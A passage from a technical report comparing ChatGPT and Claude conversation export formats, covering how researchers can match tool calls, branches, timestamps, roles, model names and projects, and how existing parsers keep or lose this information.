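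Both blocks do include the tool's name, so it is tempting to match them by name. This works if Claude used each tool once. Suppose instead that the user asks whether to quit their job and write, and Claude runs two searches:

1. `tool_use`, `web_search`: "average time to write a first novel"
2. `tool_use`, `web_search`: "savings needed before quitting a job"
3. `tool_result`, `web_search`: a page about savings
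4. `tool_result`, `web_search`: a page about writing times

Both results match both calls by name. A parser that takes the first call with the right name will attach both pages to the search about writing times. A parser that stores the calls in a dictionary keyed by name will overwrite the first call with the second and attach both pages to the search about savings. Either way, the output contains one wrong link that looks the same as the correct one.

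Matching by position is a better guess. If each result comes directly after its call, the pairs are obvious. But in the list above, the results are in the reverse order of the calls, as could happen if the second search finished first. A parser that assumed the same order would get both links wrong. It isn't documented whether Claude's exports ever contain such a sequence. Timestamps can rule out some pairs, since a result can't precede the start of its own call, but if two searches ran at the same time, either pairing would pass that test.

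pond's author left the link blank on purpose, to avoid a "name-matched guess that could point at the wrong same-named call". This is the right default for research. A parser can still use an identifier if it finds one, and it can infer a link when a message has exactly one call and one result for a tool, as long as the output marks the link as inferred. pond goes further than it needs to, because its code never looks for `tool_use_id` and would ignore the identifiers if Anthropic started to fill them in.

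Many studies won't need the links, because the number of searches, the share of results marked `is_error` and the pages found are available without them. The links matter for questions about a particular search, such as whether Claude looked for evidence against the user's plan and then ignored what it found.

### Whether edited and retried messages survive

Portable AI Memory states that "Claude conversations are linear" and leaves the parent of every converted message empty. LLM Conversations Viewer describes a "simple chronological message list", and Create Context Graph calls the list flat. But none of them reports editing a message and then checking the export for the old version. If no messages had been edited, an export would look linear whether or not Anthropic includes old versions.

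Conversations on Claude's website can branch. *Claude Branch Viewer*, a browser extension, maps each chat with every edit and retry as a branch, and lets users open and search the old branches. twilligon's *claude-backup*, an unofficial program that fetches chats through the same interface as Claude's website, saved all branches of all chats as of 31 October 2025. Anthropic therefore stored the superseded versions at that time, but this doesn't establish whether it also includes them in the export.

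twilligon's *claude2md*, which turns Claude chats into text files, looks like evidence that it does. Its description speaks of "chat exports" and says that the program can list a chat's branches and save any one of them. But the example reads a file that *claude-backup* had saved. It is therefore evidence about the website's data, and the official export may differ.

If the export omits old versions, the novel-writing conversation would contain the same four messages as ChatGPT's active path. If it includes them in chronological order, the list would have all six messages, with the two versions mixed together as in a ChatGPT export sorted by time.

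A parser can't easily tell these cases apart, because the senders alternate between `human` and `assistant` in both. Two messages in a row from Claude would suggest a retried answer, but an edited question doesn't break the alternation. The best clue to an edit is a pair of nearly identical questions, but people also repeat questions without editing.

A field naming each message's parent would settle the matter, but the export probably didn't have one in February 2026. Portable AI Memory's list doesn't include a parent field, though it is detailed enough to include a field that was always null. pond's code from June 2026 doesn't read a parent field either, but this is weaker evidence because a parser can ignore fields it doesn't need. No source reports a parent identifier in the consumer export at any date.

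Anyone with a Claude account can test this by asking Claude about walnuts, editing the question to be about chestnuts, retrying one of the answers, and requesting an export. If the word "walnuts" is in the conversation file, the export keeps the original versions of edited questions. The number of replies shows whether it keeps retried answers, and the field names in the messages show whether there is a parent field. Researchers should repeat the test for each round of data collection, because the results could change without notice.

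If Claude's export leaves out old versions, the researcher should compare Claude's agreement rate with the rate in the final version of each ChatGPT conversation. If the export includes old versions, the rate across all of ChatGPT's replies is the closer match.

*claude-backup* would recover the branches, but it is a poor choice for data donation. It needs the cookie that keeps the user logged in to Claude, and its developer warns that anyone with the cookie can act as that user. It also keeps local copies of chats that the user later deletes, which volunteers may not expect.

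### Missing files, titles and messages

Anthropic's pages conflict on whether the export contains uploaded files. *Import history from claude.ai*, in a copy from August 2026, explains how to move chats into a version of the desktop program that runs on another company's servers. It tells users who want their uploaded files to import a downloaded export, which implies that the export contains them. On 30 October, Anthropic told members of Team and Enterprise organisations that their exports leave out the contents of uploaded files, but did not say this about individual accounts. By 27 November, Anthropic said that data exports don't include the original files.

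pond's author had already found no file contents in the export by June 2026, so the August page may simply have been wrong. It is also possible that exports differed between accounts or changed over the year. A researcher can find out for a given archive by listing the contents of the ZIP.

An export may keep some of an attachment's text even if it doesn't include the file. *claude2md* checks each attachment for a field called `extracted_content` and finds it for text files and similar formats. However, the program was reading the website's data, so the field needs checking in an official export. Where it is missing, the conversation can be hard to interpret. For example, if a user attaches an essay and asks "What do you think?", and Claude calls it superb, a researcher who can't read the essay can't judge whether this was flattery.

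Titles are often missing too. Of the 1,488 conversations that pond's author counted, 225 (about 15 per cent) had an empty `name`. The author doesn't explain why. The count covers only one account, so it can't show how common this is among users, but it is enough to rule out titles as identifiers. A program that used the title as a file name could overwrite one untitled chat with the next, and a researcher who searched titles for "essay" would miss every untitled chat. It is safer to identify chats by `uuid` and search the messages themselves.

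Some conversations may have no messages, perhaps because the user opened a chat and typed nothing or because the messages were deleted. pond skips these conversations and records the reason as "empty", but its author doesn't say how many there were. Including them in a study lowers the average number of messages per chat. A parser should log how many it finds, because a parsing error can also make conversations look empty. For example, if a file called its list `messages` instead of `chat_messages`, pond would find no messages and classify every conversation as empty.

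### Other Claude files with similar fields

Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, also stores Claude's messages as JSON, but in session logs on the user's computer rather than in the consumer export. *Claude Code Transcript Format* describes these logs as files with one JSON object per line, in which each entry refers to the one before it. Anthropic's import tool reads chats from the export, then separately scans the computer for sessions from Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product.

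A third format comes from the Compliance API, which lets companies on the Enterprise plan retrieve their employees' chats for legal and security reviews. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* documents the API. This format is the easiest to confuse with the consumer export because it also uses `chat_messages`.

| | Consumer export | Compliance API | Claude Code log |
|---|---|---|---|
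| Messages | `chat_messages` list | `chat_messages` list | one entry per line |
| Author | `sender` | `role` | `type` for the entry |
| Link from tool result to call | missing or null | `tool_use_id` | `tool_use_id` |
| Link to previous message | none reported | none in the documented example | `parentUuid` |

The other two formats show that Anthropic records which result belongs to which call in at least some of its products. But they can't supply this information where a consumer export lacks it, because they cover different accounts or conversations. A parser should identify the format before it reads any messages. LLM Conversations Viewer does this by checking for both `chat_messages` and `uuid`, so it should reject a chat from the Compliance API, whose identifier field is `id`.

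## How timestamps, roles, model names and projects can be matched

Most fields in a ChatGPT export have a counterpart in a Claude export, but few can go into a shared table unchanged. Timestamps need converting, and renaming the roles isn't enough because the two exports divide an answer differently. Model names and projects are harder to match because only ChatGPT's export is known to record which model produced an answer, and nobody has reported a field that links a Claude chat to its project.

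### The fields side by side

The table draws on *Data Models*, on the two field lists that Portable AI Memory published in February 2026, and on a ChatGPT message that a user posted in 2024 in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*. All of these sources are older than the changes OpenAI made in summer 2026.

| What the field holds | ChatGPT | Claude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
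| Conversation identifier | `id` | `uuid` | direct match |
| Conversation title | `title` | `name` | direct match |
| Message identifier | `id` | `uuid` | direct match |
| Start of conversation | `create_time` | `created_at` | match after conversion |
| Last change to conversation | `update_time` | `updated_at` | match after conversion |
| Time of message | `create_time` | `created_at` | match after conversion, if both mark the same event |
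| Author | `author.role` | `sender` | match after conversion |
| Reasoning | `thoughts` messages | `thinking` blocks | match after conversion |
| Tool output | `tool` messages | `tool_result` blocks | match after conversion |
| Model behind an answer | `metadata.model_slug` | none reported | ChatGPT only |
| Conversation's default model | `default_model_slug` | none reported | ChatGPT only |
| Link to previous message | `parent` | none reported | ChatGPT only |
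| Account identifier on each chat | none listed | `account.uuid` | Claude only |
| Start and stop time of each block | none listed | `start_timestamp`, `stop_timestamp` | Claude only |
| `content` | one object with a single content type | a list of blocks | same name, different meaning |
| `name` | the tool that produced a message | the chat's title, or a tool inside a block | same name, different meaning |
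| `summary` | a short version of a reasoning step | a description of the whole chat | same name, different meaning |

The fields in the last three rows are the most dangerous to treat as equivalent, because code that does so often runs without an error. For example, in Python, `len(content)` returns the number of blocks for a Claude message, but it returns 2 for a plain ChatGPT message because the object has two fields, `content_type` and `parts`. That 2 could pass for a real block count, so the mistake is easy to miss.

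Even fields that match directly, such as ChatGPT's title and Claude's `name`, need a rule for missing values. The reference page for chatgpt_to_markdown, the converter that *Data Models* documents, allows a ChatGPT title to be null, while untitled Claude chats have an empty string as their `name`. If both values were copied unchanged, a search for null titles would miss the untitled Claude chats.

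### Converting the times

ChatGPT's conversation file stores times as Unix time, the number of seconds since midnight on 1 January 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Claude's file stores them as ISO 8601 text, which gives the date, then the letter T, then the time. A Z at the end means UTC.

The sample ChatGPT conversation from LLM Conversations Viewer starts at 1699564800.0, which converts to `2023-11-09T21:20:00Z`. The number is a count of seconds from 1 January 1970, equal to 19,670 days of 86,400 seconds plus 76,800 seconds. The full days lead to 9 November 2023, and the remaining seconds are 21 hours and 20 minutes.

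A library will do this arithmetic, but the program has to supply the timestamp in the right unit. JavaScript's `Date` expects milliseconds. If a program passes it 1699564800 without multiplying by 1,000, the conversation will be dated to the afternoon of 20 January 1970, an error large enough to find easily.

This function accepts both formats:

```
from datetime import datetime, timezone

def to_utc(value):
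    if value is None or value == "":
        return None
    if isinstance(value, (int, float)):
        return datetime.fromtimestamp(value, tz=timezone.utc)
    moment = datetime.fromisoformat(value.replace("Z", "+00:00"))
    if moment.tzinfo is None:
        raise ValueError("no time zone in " + value)
    return moment.astimezone(timezone.utc)
```

Without the `tz` argument, Python returns the local time of the computer running the script, so two researchers in different time zones would get different results from the same file. Portable AI Memory includes `tz` in its conversion rule.

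It is best to compare the converted times as time values. Python writes the example as `2023-11-09T21:20:00+00:00`, which is the same moment as the version ending in Z but a different string. A script that removes duplicates by comparing strings would keep both.

Even a parser that reads only ChatGPT exports needs the function. According to *Data Models*, `create_time` is ISO 8601 text in the file of answer ratings but a number in the conversation file.

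ChatGPT's timestamps can include fractions of a second. The message in the 2024 forum thread has a `create_time` of 1725512345.12345. The poster had clearly replaced the digits but presumably kept the same number of them. JavaScript's `Date` would cut this to milliseconds, which is precise enough for almost any study of conversations. Rounding to whole seconds is riskier because two pieces of one ChatGPT answer could end up with the same time, although the parent links would still give their order.

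Missing times cause less obvious errors. *Data Models* allows a null time on a ChatGPT message, and chatgpt_to_markdown's reference page also allows one for the start of a conversation. JavaScript turns a null into midnight on 1 January 1970. If a Claude message has no readable `created_at`, pond gives it the start time of its conversation. A message from the fortieth day of a chat would then appear on the first, which is harder to notice than a date in 1970. For research, it is better to leave missing times empty and count them.

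Neither file is known to record the user's local time. At 21:20 UTC on that day in November 2023, it was 13:20 in Los Angeles, 22:20 in Berlin and 06:20 the next morning in Tokyo. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied ChatGPT exports donated by 80 people, 33.75 per cent of them from the United States and 62.5 per cent from Europe. If a researcher grouped messages from such a sample by UTC hour to test whether chatbots flatter people more in the middle of the night, messages Europeans sent at night would be mixed with messages Americans sent in the evening. Researchers can ask volunteers for their time zone, but the answer may be wrong for messages they sent while travelling.

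### What a message's time marks

A message's timestamp could mark when the user pressed send, when the model began to answer or when it finished. In its Compliance API for companies, Anthropic defines `created_at` as the time a user's message was sent or the time Claude finished generating its reply. The consumer export also has a `created_at` field, which may well follow the same rule, but Anthropic doesn't say so. For ChatGPT, *Data Models* gives the format of `create_time` but not the event it marks.

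Measured response times can change a lot depending on whether an answer's timestamp marks the start or the end of generation. Suppose a user sends a question at 09:15:00, the first word of the answer appears three seconds later, and the last word appears at 09:15:40. The user replies at 09:17:00. If the timestamp marks the start, the chatbot appears to have taken 3 seconds and the user 117. If it marks the end, the chatbot appears to have taken 40 seconds and the user 80. A study that subtracted the timestamps in both exports could find that Claude is slower than ChatGPT and that its users reply faster, only because the two companies record time differently.

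The published samples don't show whether an answer's timestamp marks when the answer started or when it finished. In LLM Conversations Viewer's examples, ChatGPT's answer comes 20 seconds after the question and Claude's comes 15 seconds after, but these conversations are invented. A better test is to ask each chatbot for a very long answer, note when it starts and ends, and compare those times with the timestamp in the export.

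Claude's block times are more promising. For an invented question sent at 09:15:00, they might look like this:

| Block | Start | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| `thinking` | 09:15:02 | 09:15:10 |
| `tool_use` | 09:15:10 | 09:15:11 |
| `tool_result` | 09:15:14 | 09:15:14 |
| `text` | 09:15:15 | 09:15:40 |

Claude started 2 seconds after the question, the first words of the answer appeared after 15, and the answer was complete after 40. The block lengths add up to only 34 seconds because they leave out the wait for the search and the other gaps. If two searches overlapped, the sum would be too high. It is safer to measure from the question to the last block's stop time.

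This would measure Claude's response time if the fields are filled in and mean what their names suggest. Portable AI Memory says only that blocks "may include" them, without saying how many do. ChatGPT's nearest equivalents are the separate times of the messages that make up an answer and the label "Thought for 12s", which covers only the reasoning. The exports can't be used to compare the two chatbots' speed until someone tests what ChatGPT's times record.

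Conversation-level timestamps need similar care. When the Compliance API sorts chats by `updated_at`, a chat reappears in the list if someone adds a message, moves the chat into or out of a project, or deletes it. If the consumer export updates the field in the same way, a chat from March that its owner moved into a project in August would seem to have lasted five months. Measuring from the first message to the last avoids this, but the durations can still be long. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an average conversation duration of 16.6 hours in the same donated dataset, with a spread of 198.7 hours, presumably because some people returned to old chats weeks later.

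### Matching the roles

Changing Claude's `human` to `user` and keeping `assistant` takes one line of code. The rest of the mapping takes more code because ChatGPT's role applies to a whole message, while a single Claude message can contain several kinds of material.

| In the shared table | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | `user` messages, except custom instructions | `text` blocks from `human` |
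| Answer | `text` messages from `assistant`, except reasoning | `text` blocks from `assistant` |
| Reasoning | `thoughts` messages | `thinking` blocks |
| Request to a tool | `code` messages, for code | `tool_use` blocks |
| Tool output | other messages from `tool` | `tool_result` blocks |
| Added context | `system` messages | none reported |

The fourth row shows that the role alone doesn't always identify who wrote the text. According to *Data Models*, the code that ChatGPT sends to a tool has the role `tool`. In Claude's file, the request is inside a message from `assistant`. The model wrote the request in both cases, but a word count by role would include it in the assistant's total only for Claude.

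To make the files comparable, a parser can either merge ChatGPT's messages into turns or split each Claude message into its blocks, with one row per block. Splitting is better for storage, since a researcher can rebuild the turns later but can't easily take a merged turn apart. Each row then needs the original message's identifier and the block's position in that message. pond builds its identifiers from these two values. It also labels tool results as "injected" and other blocks as "conversational", which makes it easy to leave out text that neither the user nor Claude wrote.

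In the example of asking how long it takes to write a novel, with one web search, splitting turns Claude's single message into four rows: reasoning, search request, search result and answer. ChatGPT's chain of messages becomes much the same rows, perhaps with an extra one for the label that shows its thinking time. Counting the answers now gives one for each chatbot.

The parser also has to match tool output to the user's question. In a Claude export, the output is normally in the same message as the answer, so the question is the user's message just before it. In a ChatGPT export, the parser has to follow the `parent` links. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes doing this for ChatGPT's memory tool, which saves facts about the user. The researchers traced each tool message back to the ChatGPT message that called the tool, and then to the user's message that triggered the call. The 2024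 forum poster used the same links to find the prompt for an image, and found it several steps back.

Tool names need their own list of equivalents. *Data Models* calls ChatGPT's search tool `web.search`, while the name in Claude's blocks is `web_search`. The forum message gives `dalle.text2im` as the name of the image tool. A researcher who counts searches by one exact name will miss the other chatbot's searches.

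### Which model wrote the answer

ChatGPT and Claude both let users choose between models, which can differ in how readily they agree with people. ChatGPT messages can include the model in `model_slug`, a short identifier such as `gpt-4o`. LLM Conversations Viewer claims that every message includes the model, but in its own sample only the answer does. Portable AI Memory tells parsers to copy the field "if present".

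`default_model_slug` is a poor substitute for the model recorded on each answer. *Data Models* gives `gpt-4o`, `auto` and null as example values for the conversation, and `auto` doesn't name a model but presumably means that ChatGPT chose one. A parser should take the model from the answer itself and leave the field blank if none is recorded there.

The slug on a tool message can also differ from the model that produced the content. The image message from 2024 has a `model_slug` of `gpt-4o`, although the tool in its `name` field is DALL-E. The slug probably refers to the model that requested the image, so counting every message with a slug would attribute the image to `gpt-4o`.

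The strongest evidence on model names in Claude exports comes from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of exports collected from users of four chatbots. Its breakdown of citations by model lists twelve names for ChatGPT, three for xAI's Grok and two for DeepSeek. Claude has only a dash, although 102 people had donated 9,267 Claude conversations. The paper doesn't explain the dash, but it says that fields an export doesn't provide "remain missing" in the shared table.

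Other sources also suggest that Claude exports don't include a model name. Portable AI Memory's field list from February 2026 has no model field for Claude, and LLM Conversations Viewer keeps a model name for ChatGPT but not for Claude. pond's code from June 2026 doesn't read one either, though this is weaker evidence. No source describes a consumer Claude export with a model field. None of these observations is later than September 2026, so it is worth checking the field names in a new export for `model`.

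Anthropic has the missing model and project information. *Claude Exporter*, a browser extension that agoramachina wrote to save chats directly from Claude's website, lets users sort them by model and by project. Logs from Claude Code also name the model, but Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary* explains that some entries that look like Claude's have "synthetic" in place of a model name because the program wrote them without using a model.

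Where model names do exist, researchers need to standardise them. Amani and colleagues' list for ChatGPT includes `gpt-5`, `gpt-5-instant` and `gpt-5-thinking`, and a researcher has to decide whether to treat these as one model or three. It also includes `text-davinci-002-render-sha`, which few users would recognise as a model they had used. The table should keep the original slug next to any simplified name.

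Distinctions between models can affect results. In the same study, ChatGPT cited 18.6 per cent of the web pages it found when the model was `gpt-4-1`, but only 6.0 per cent with `gpt-5-2-thinking`. Claude's figure of 19.9 per cent was an average over an unknown mixture of models.

### What organisations can get from Anthropic

The Compliance API supplies much of what the consumer export lacks. Each chat it returns has `model` and `project_id` fields, and Anthropic documents both.

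| | Claude consumer export | Anthropic's Compliance API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | no field reported | one per chat |
| Project | no link reported | one identifier per chat |
| Meaning of message times | undocumented | documented |
| Chats the user deleted | left out | listed without their content |
| Who can get the data | the user, sometimes with an owner's permission | the organisation |

In Anthropic's example, the model name applies to the whole chat, and individual messages have no model field. If a user switches models during a chat, that name can't identify the model behind every answer. The documentation doesn't specify whether the field gives the first model, the last one or the current setting. ChatGPT's consumer export can include a model name for each answer.

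After a user deletes a chat on the website, the API still lists it with the date of deletion but no title or text, unless the organisation has removed it permanently. A researcher could therefore work out what share of chats users had deleted, which isn't possible with the consumer export.

But the API is awkward for data donation. Only an organisation on the Enterprise plan can use it, with a special access key, and by default it lists every chat in the organisation. The key holder can limit the request to up to ten named users. A study would need the employer's cooperation and would have to collect chats only from employees who had agreed. Volunteers might also talk differently to a chatbot when they know their employer can read the results.

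OpenAI also has a Compliance API, but its list of conversations may not include the model used. In the forum thread *Feature Request*, a customer who wanted to measure use by model asked OpenAI to add it. The post mentions GPT-5 but has no clear date, and OpenAI may have changed the API since.

### Why a release date doesn't identify the model

The file has no model name. Inferring it from the newest Claude model on the day of each answer assumes that everyone moves to a new model when it comes out. For example, Amani and colleagues give February 2026 as the release date of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an answer from March would be labelled Sonnet 4.6.

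Anthropic lets Claude Code users switch models in the middle of a session, and the program saves the choice as the default for new sessions. Newer models may also require an update. Opus 4.8, for example, works only with Claude Code version 2.1.154 or later, so two people using Claude Code on the same afternoon could have different models available if only one had updated. These rules apply to Claude Code, not the chat website, but agoramachina's extension can sort website chats by model, which suggests that people use more than one model there too.

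Guessing the model from a conversation's date is less reliable when the conversation spans a long period. If someone starts a conversation in January and returns to it in March, the start date can point to one model and the date of the last message to another. The `thinking` blocks don't identify the model either, because they show only that Claude reasoned before answering, which more than one model can do.

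A release date can still rule models out. An answer from January 2026 can't have come from Sonnet 4.6, unless the user had early access. Dividing the answers into those before and after a release is therefore reasonable, as long as the labels name the periods and not the models. A change between the periods might come from the new model, new features or users asking different questions.

A researcher who still wants to use the rule can test it first on ChatGPT exports, which have both dates and model names. The test is to hide the names, guess each model from the date, and count the mistakes. The error rate for Claude may be different, but the rule would be hard to defend if it failed on ChatGPT.

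### Linking chats to projects

In both products, a project is a folder for related chats, with shared instructions and reference documents. Someone might have one project for their novel and another for their divorce. A researcher may need to know which project a chat belongs to, because the shared instructions can change the answers. If a user has instructed Claude to be brutally honest throughout a project, the lack of flattery in those chats is weak evidence of how Claude behaves without that instruction.

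In February 2026, Portable AI Memory found six fields for each project in Claude's `projects.json`: an identifier, a name, a description, the shared instructions (`prompt_template`), the documents (`docs`) and the creator. So the file holds the instructions but doesn't show which chats they applied to. Brads777 writes in *Claude Project Export* that conversations have no `project_uuid` field.

Brads777's program guesses which chats belong to a project from the project's name. For a project called "NEU Marketing 2700", it selects chats whose titles contain "NEU", "marketing" or "2700". The developer warns that this can include unrelated chats, especially for projects with names like "Test". It must also miss every relevant chat without a title.

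The export's better clues are the project's documents and `memories.json`, which can hold a text about each project, filed under the project's identifier, with sections on its purpose, current state and key learnings. A researcher could compare both with the messages. This would work for untitled chats, but any match would still be a guess and should be labeled as one in the table.

pond's output contains a related trap. Every session in pond must belong to a project, so for Claude exports the program fills its `project` field with the account identifier. Anyone who groups the result by project will find that each user has exactly one, containing everything they ever asked.

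Anthropic says its import tool turns imported projects into "Spaces" in the desktop program and shows imported chats in the sidebar. In its instructions, Anthropic doesn't say that the chats end up inside the right Space.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT's file links conversations to projects. In *Exporting ChatGPT History*, the user kingpoop asked OpenAI for a way to export a single project, saying the only workaround was to export everything and filter the conversation file, which was "extremely time consuming". The file may have no usable link, or the user may not have found it.

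The published field lists don't name a field for projects or for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with someone's own instructions. *Data Models* mentions unnamed "additional flags" on each conversation, which could include such a field. The 2024 forum message contains an empty entry called `gizmo` in the data about an image. "Gizmo" is an internal name for custom GPTs, so fields with that word in their names are a good place to start.

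An account holder can find the field that records a chat's project by creating three short chats: an ordinary one, one in a project and one with a custom GPT. After requesting an export, they can check which fields differ between the three conversation objects. They can also create a fourth chat in a project and move it out before the export, to see whether the file still records its former project.

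## What existing parsers and common formats keep and discard

Developers have written programs that read these exports, and a few have published common formats. None of the six projects compared here clearly keeps everything from both files. Some aim for readable text and drop much of the structure, while others keep more of the structure but produce output that is hard to read without another program.

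This report has already mentioned five of the six: chatgpt_to_markdown (the converter behind *ChatGPT Export Format*), LLM Conversations Viewer, Superkikim's Nexus AI Chat Importer, pond and Portable AI Memory. The sixth is HAEVN, a browser extension with a command-line tool that saves chats from ChatGPT, Claude and other sites. HAEVN's *Data Formats* describes its common format.

### Six tools compared

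In these tables, "not stated" means that the project's main page or format page doesn't cover the point. The tool may still handle it.

| Tool | Branches | Hidden messages | Reasoning | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt_to_markdown | active path only | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| LLM Conversations Viewer | active path only | not stated | no field listed | no field listed |
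| Nexus AI Chat Importer | not stated for ChatGPT | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| pond | separate, linked conversations | kept, with a label | own type | own type |
| HAEVN | parent links | not stated | own type | own type |
| Portable AI Memory | parent links | no field listed | flag on the message | list on the message |

| Tool | Unknown content | Original data | Chatbot exports covered |
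|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt_to_markdown | not stated | not stated | ChatGPT |
| LLM Conversations Viewer | error if it can't recognise the file | no field listed | ChatGPT, Claude, Z.ai |
| Nexus AI Chat Importer | import report lists what it left out | not stated | ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral Vibe, Perplexity, Grok |
| pond | copied in as text | full copy | Claude |
| HAEVN | not stated | no field shown | ChatGPT and others |
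| Portable AI Memory | a field for leftovers | a field for leftovers, plus a checksum of the file | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Copilot |

As of version 0.16.0, pond reads sessions from about a dozen coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, but it lists no parser for ChatGPT exports. Its design is worth studying, but anyone using it to put ChatGPT and Claude exports into one table would have to write the ChatGPT parser themselves.

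Nexus has the best evidence of maintenance. Its listing shows 30 updates, and version 1.8.1, from around the start of October 2026, fixes problems with recent ChatGPT exports. The pond project is also active. Its newest test samples for other programs date from 24 August 2026, but its sample of a Claude export dates from 4 June. The project lists that sample among its real captures, but it is described as synthetic in a comment in the June code, so the date may not show when anyone last checked a real export.

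The other four projects are harder to judge. Portable AI Memory's rules for ChatGPT date from February 2026 and the copy of chatgpt_to_markdown's documentation dates from April, both before OpenAI's changes in May and June. The format pages of LLM Conversations Viewer and HAEVN have no dates. Anyone choosing one of these projects should first run it on a new export and compare the result with a few chats on screen.

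### Flat lists and linked messages

A flat format stores a conversation as a list of messages in order, with no links between them. LLM Conversations Viewer uses this format. Claude's file needs little work because it is already a list. For ChatGPT, the viewer keeps only the messages on the active path. It keeps four of the six messages in the earlier conversation about writing a novel, where the user asks about quitting their own job and then edits the question to be about their brother's.

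The viewer can export its flat version and import it again, and according to its documentation, all metadata survives unchanged. The branches do not, because the viewer discards them before exporting. Its format also allows only three roles (user, assistant and system), so there is no obvious place for ChatGPT's tool messages.

A linked format stores the identifier of the previous message with each message. It can hold both exports, because a conversation without branches is simply one in which every parent has one child. This makes it a better common format than a flat list. A researcher can always produce a flat list from linked messages, but can't recover abandoned branches from a flat list.

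Claude's export has no reported parent field, so a converter's developer has to decide whether to add parent links. The converter could make each message the child of the one before it in the list, which would be correct if the list contains a single version of the conversation. But if the export also includes the old versions of edited questions, which no one seems to have tested, some links would be wrong, because an edited question would appear to follow Claude's answer to the original version.

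pond handles branches in another way. In pond's *Specification v1*, each session (its word for a conversation) is a plain list, and a branch becomes a new session with a copy of the earlier messages. The new session records which session it came from and where it split off. The novel-writing conversation would become two sessions of four messages each. The two shared messages would keep the same identifiers in both, so a researcher could count them once.

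This works well for coding agents that start separate sessions, but less well for ChatGPT. If the user edits the question about their brother and then edits a later question in that new branch, the second edit creates a branch of a branch. Version 0.2.7 of the specification postpones support for this and requires pond to report an error if it has to restore such a chain.

### Where Portable AI Memory loses information

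Portable AI Memory's *Conversations Schema* gives every message a `parent_id` and a `children_ids` list. In the novel-writing conversation, both versions of the question would have A1 (the first answer) as their parent, so the format would keep the whole tree.

But the schema has no field for `current_node`, ChatGPT's marker for the active path, and Portable AI Memory's ChatGPT mapping doesn't mention it either. After conversion, a researcher could see that the user asked about two people's jobs, but not which version was on screen when the user requested the export.

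A converter could save `current_node` in `raw_metadata`, a field for anything that has no place elsewhere. Gines (2026) writes in *Specification v1.0* that this field allows "lossless round-tripping", which means converting a file and converting it back without losing anything, but this works only if the converter fills the field. Under the Portable AI Memory mapping for Claude, developers should keep the start and stop times of blocks "if needed" and discard `token_budget` blocks. Losing `token_budget` is harmless, but without the times, researchers could not study how long Claude took to answer.

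Portable AI Memory sets `parent_id` to null on every Claude message, but its schema also uses null to mark the first message of a conversation. A program that follows the links would therefore read a four-message Claude chat as four separate conversations of one message each. To read the chat correctly, the program needs a special rule for Claude that takes the message order from the list, and a common format is largely meant to avoid such provider-specific rules.

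The schema also requires a time for every message. A message in ChatGPT's file can have a null time (see the field notes in *Data Models*), so a converter has to invent a time, drop the message or produce an invalid file. ChatGPT's empty root node has no time or role, but the converter can safely leave it out if it also sets the next message's parent to null.

Reasoning is the most serious case for anyone studying flattery. Suppose Claude's reasoning is "This plan is risky, but they sound excited" and its answer is "Go for it!" The export stores these as two blocks of one message. The published mapping turns both into ordinary text and flags the whole message as `is_thought`, which marks reasoning that is "not part of visible conversation". A program that hides flagged messages would therefore hide "Go for it!" too, while one that ignores the flag would show the doubts as part of the answer,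 making Claude look more candid than it was.

A converter can avoid this by splitting the message in two before setting the flag. Portable AI Memory already turns tool results into separate messages, but its rules don't do the same for reasoning. They also move tool calls out of the sequence of blocks and into a list on the message, so a reader can no longer tell whether Claude searched before or after writing a particular paragraph.

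### Where HAEVN loses information

Each entry in HAEVN's format is a whole turn, with one user request, a list of responses and a `parentId` that points to an earlier entry. The novel-writing conversation needs three entries, one for the opening question and its answer and one for each of the two versions of the job question, which share a parent.

When ChatGPT reasons, runs code and then answers, HAEVN can store all of it in one response, so the turn count is correct. HAEVN also has separate types for reasoning, tool calls and tool results, which avoids Portable AI Memory's problem with Claude's doubts.

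The list of responses is presumably there for regenerated answers. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job, and ChatGPT tells them to go ahead. They ask for a new answer, and this time it advises them to wait. Then they write, "Great, I'll do that." HAEVN would store both answers in one entry and the user's reply in another:

```
{"t1": {"parentId": null,
        "request": "Should I quit my job?",
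        "responses": ["Yes, go ahead.", "No, wait a year."]},
 "t2": {"parentId": "t1",
        "request": "Great, I'll do that.",
        "responses": ["Good luck!"]}}
```

This shortened version of the format omits the dates and the inner lists of parts. The reply's `parentId` points to the whole entry, so it doesn't show which answer the user accepted. ChatGPT's own file does, because the parent of the user's message is one particular answer.

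HAEVN's example has no identifier, time or model name on individual responses, so it can't settle the question. The program may store more than the example shows. The HAEVN installation page advertises "branch navigation" in the command-line tool, so the program keeps at least some branches. A researcher could test this by regenerating an answer, replying to the first version, and checking what HAEVN saves.

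### Converting two short exchanges

The record in this section avoids most of these losses by using one row for each piece of a message and keeping the original object beside it. It is an illustration, not an existing standard. Here is an invented ChatGPT exchange:

```
{"id": "c-1", "title": "Writing a novel", "current_node": "A1",
 "mapping": {
  "root": {"id": "root", "parent": null, "children": ["U1"], "message": null},
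  "U1": {"id": "U1", "parent": "root", "children": ["A1"],
   "message": {"id": "U1", "author": {"role": "user"},
    "create_time": 1770110100.0, "weight": 1.0,
    "content": {"content_type": "text",
                "parts": ["How long does a novel take?"]}}},
  "A1": {"id": "A1", "parent": "U1", "children": [],
   "message": {"id": "A1", "author": {"role": "assistant"},
    "create_time": 1770110104.5, "weight": 1.0,
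    "content": {"content_type": "text", "parts": ["Often two years."]},
    "metadata": {"model_slug": "gpt-5"}}}}}
```

The same user asks Claude five minutes later:

```
{"uuid": "c-2", "name": "", "created_at": "2026-02-03T09:20:00Z",
 "chat_messages": [
  {"uuid": "m-1", "sender": "human",
   "created_at": "2026-02-03T09:20:00Z",
   "text": "How long does a novel take?",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "How long does a novel take?"}]},
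  {"uuid": "m-2", "sender": "assistant",
   "created_at": "2026-02-03T09:20:06Z",
   "text": "Two years or more.",
   "content": [{"type": "thinking", "thinking": "A rough range will do."},
               {"type": "text", "text": "Two years or more."}]}]}
```

The converter applies the rules for times and roles described earlier. ChatGPT's answer becomes this record:

```
{"provider": "chatgpt", "conversation_id": "c-1",
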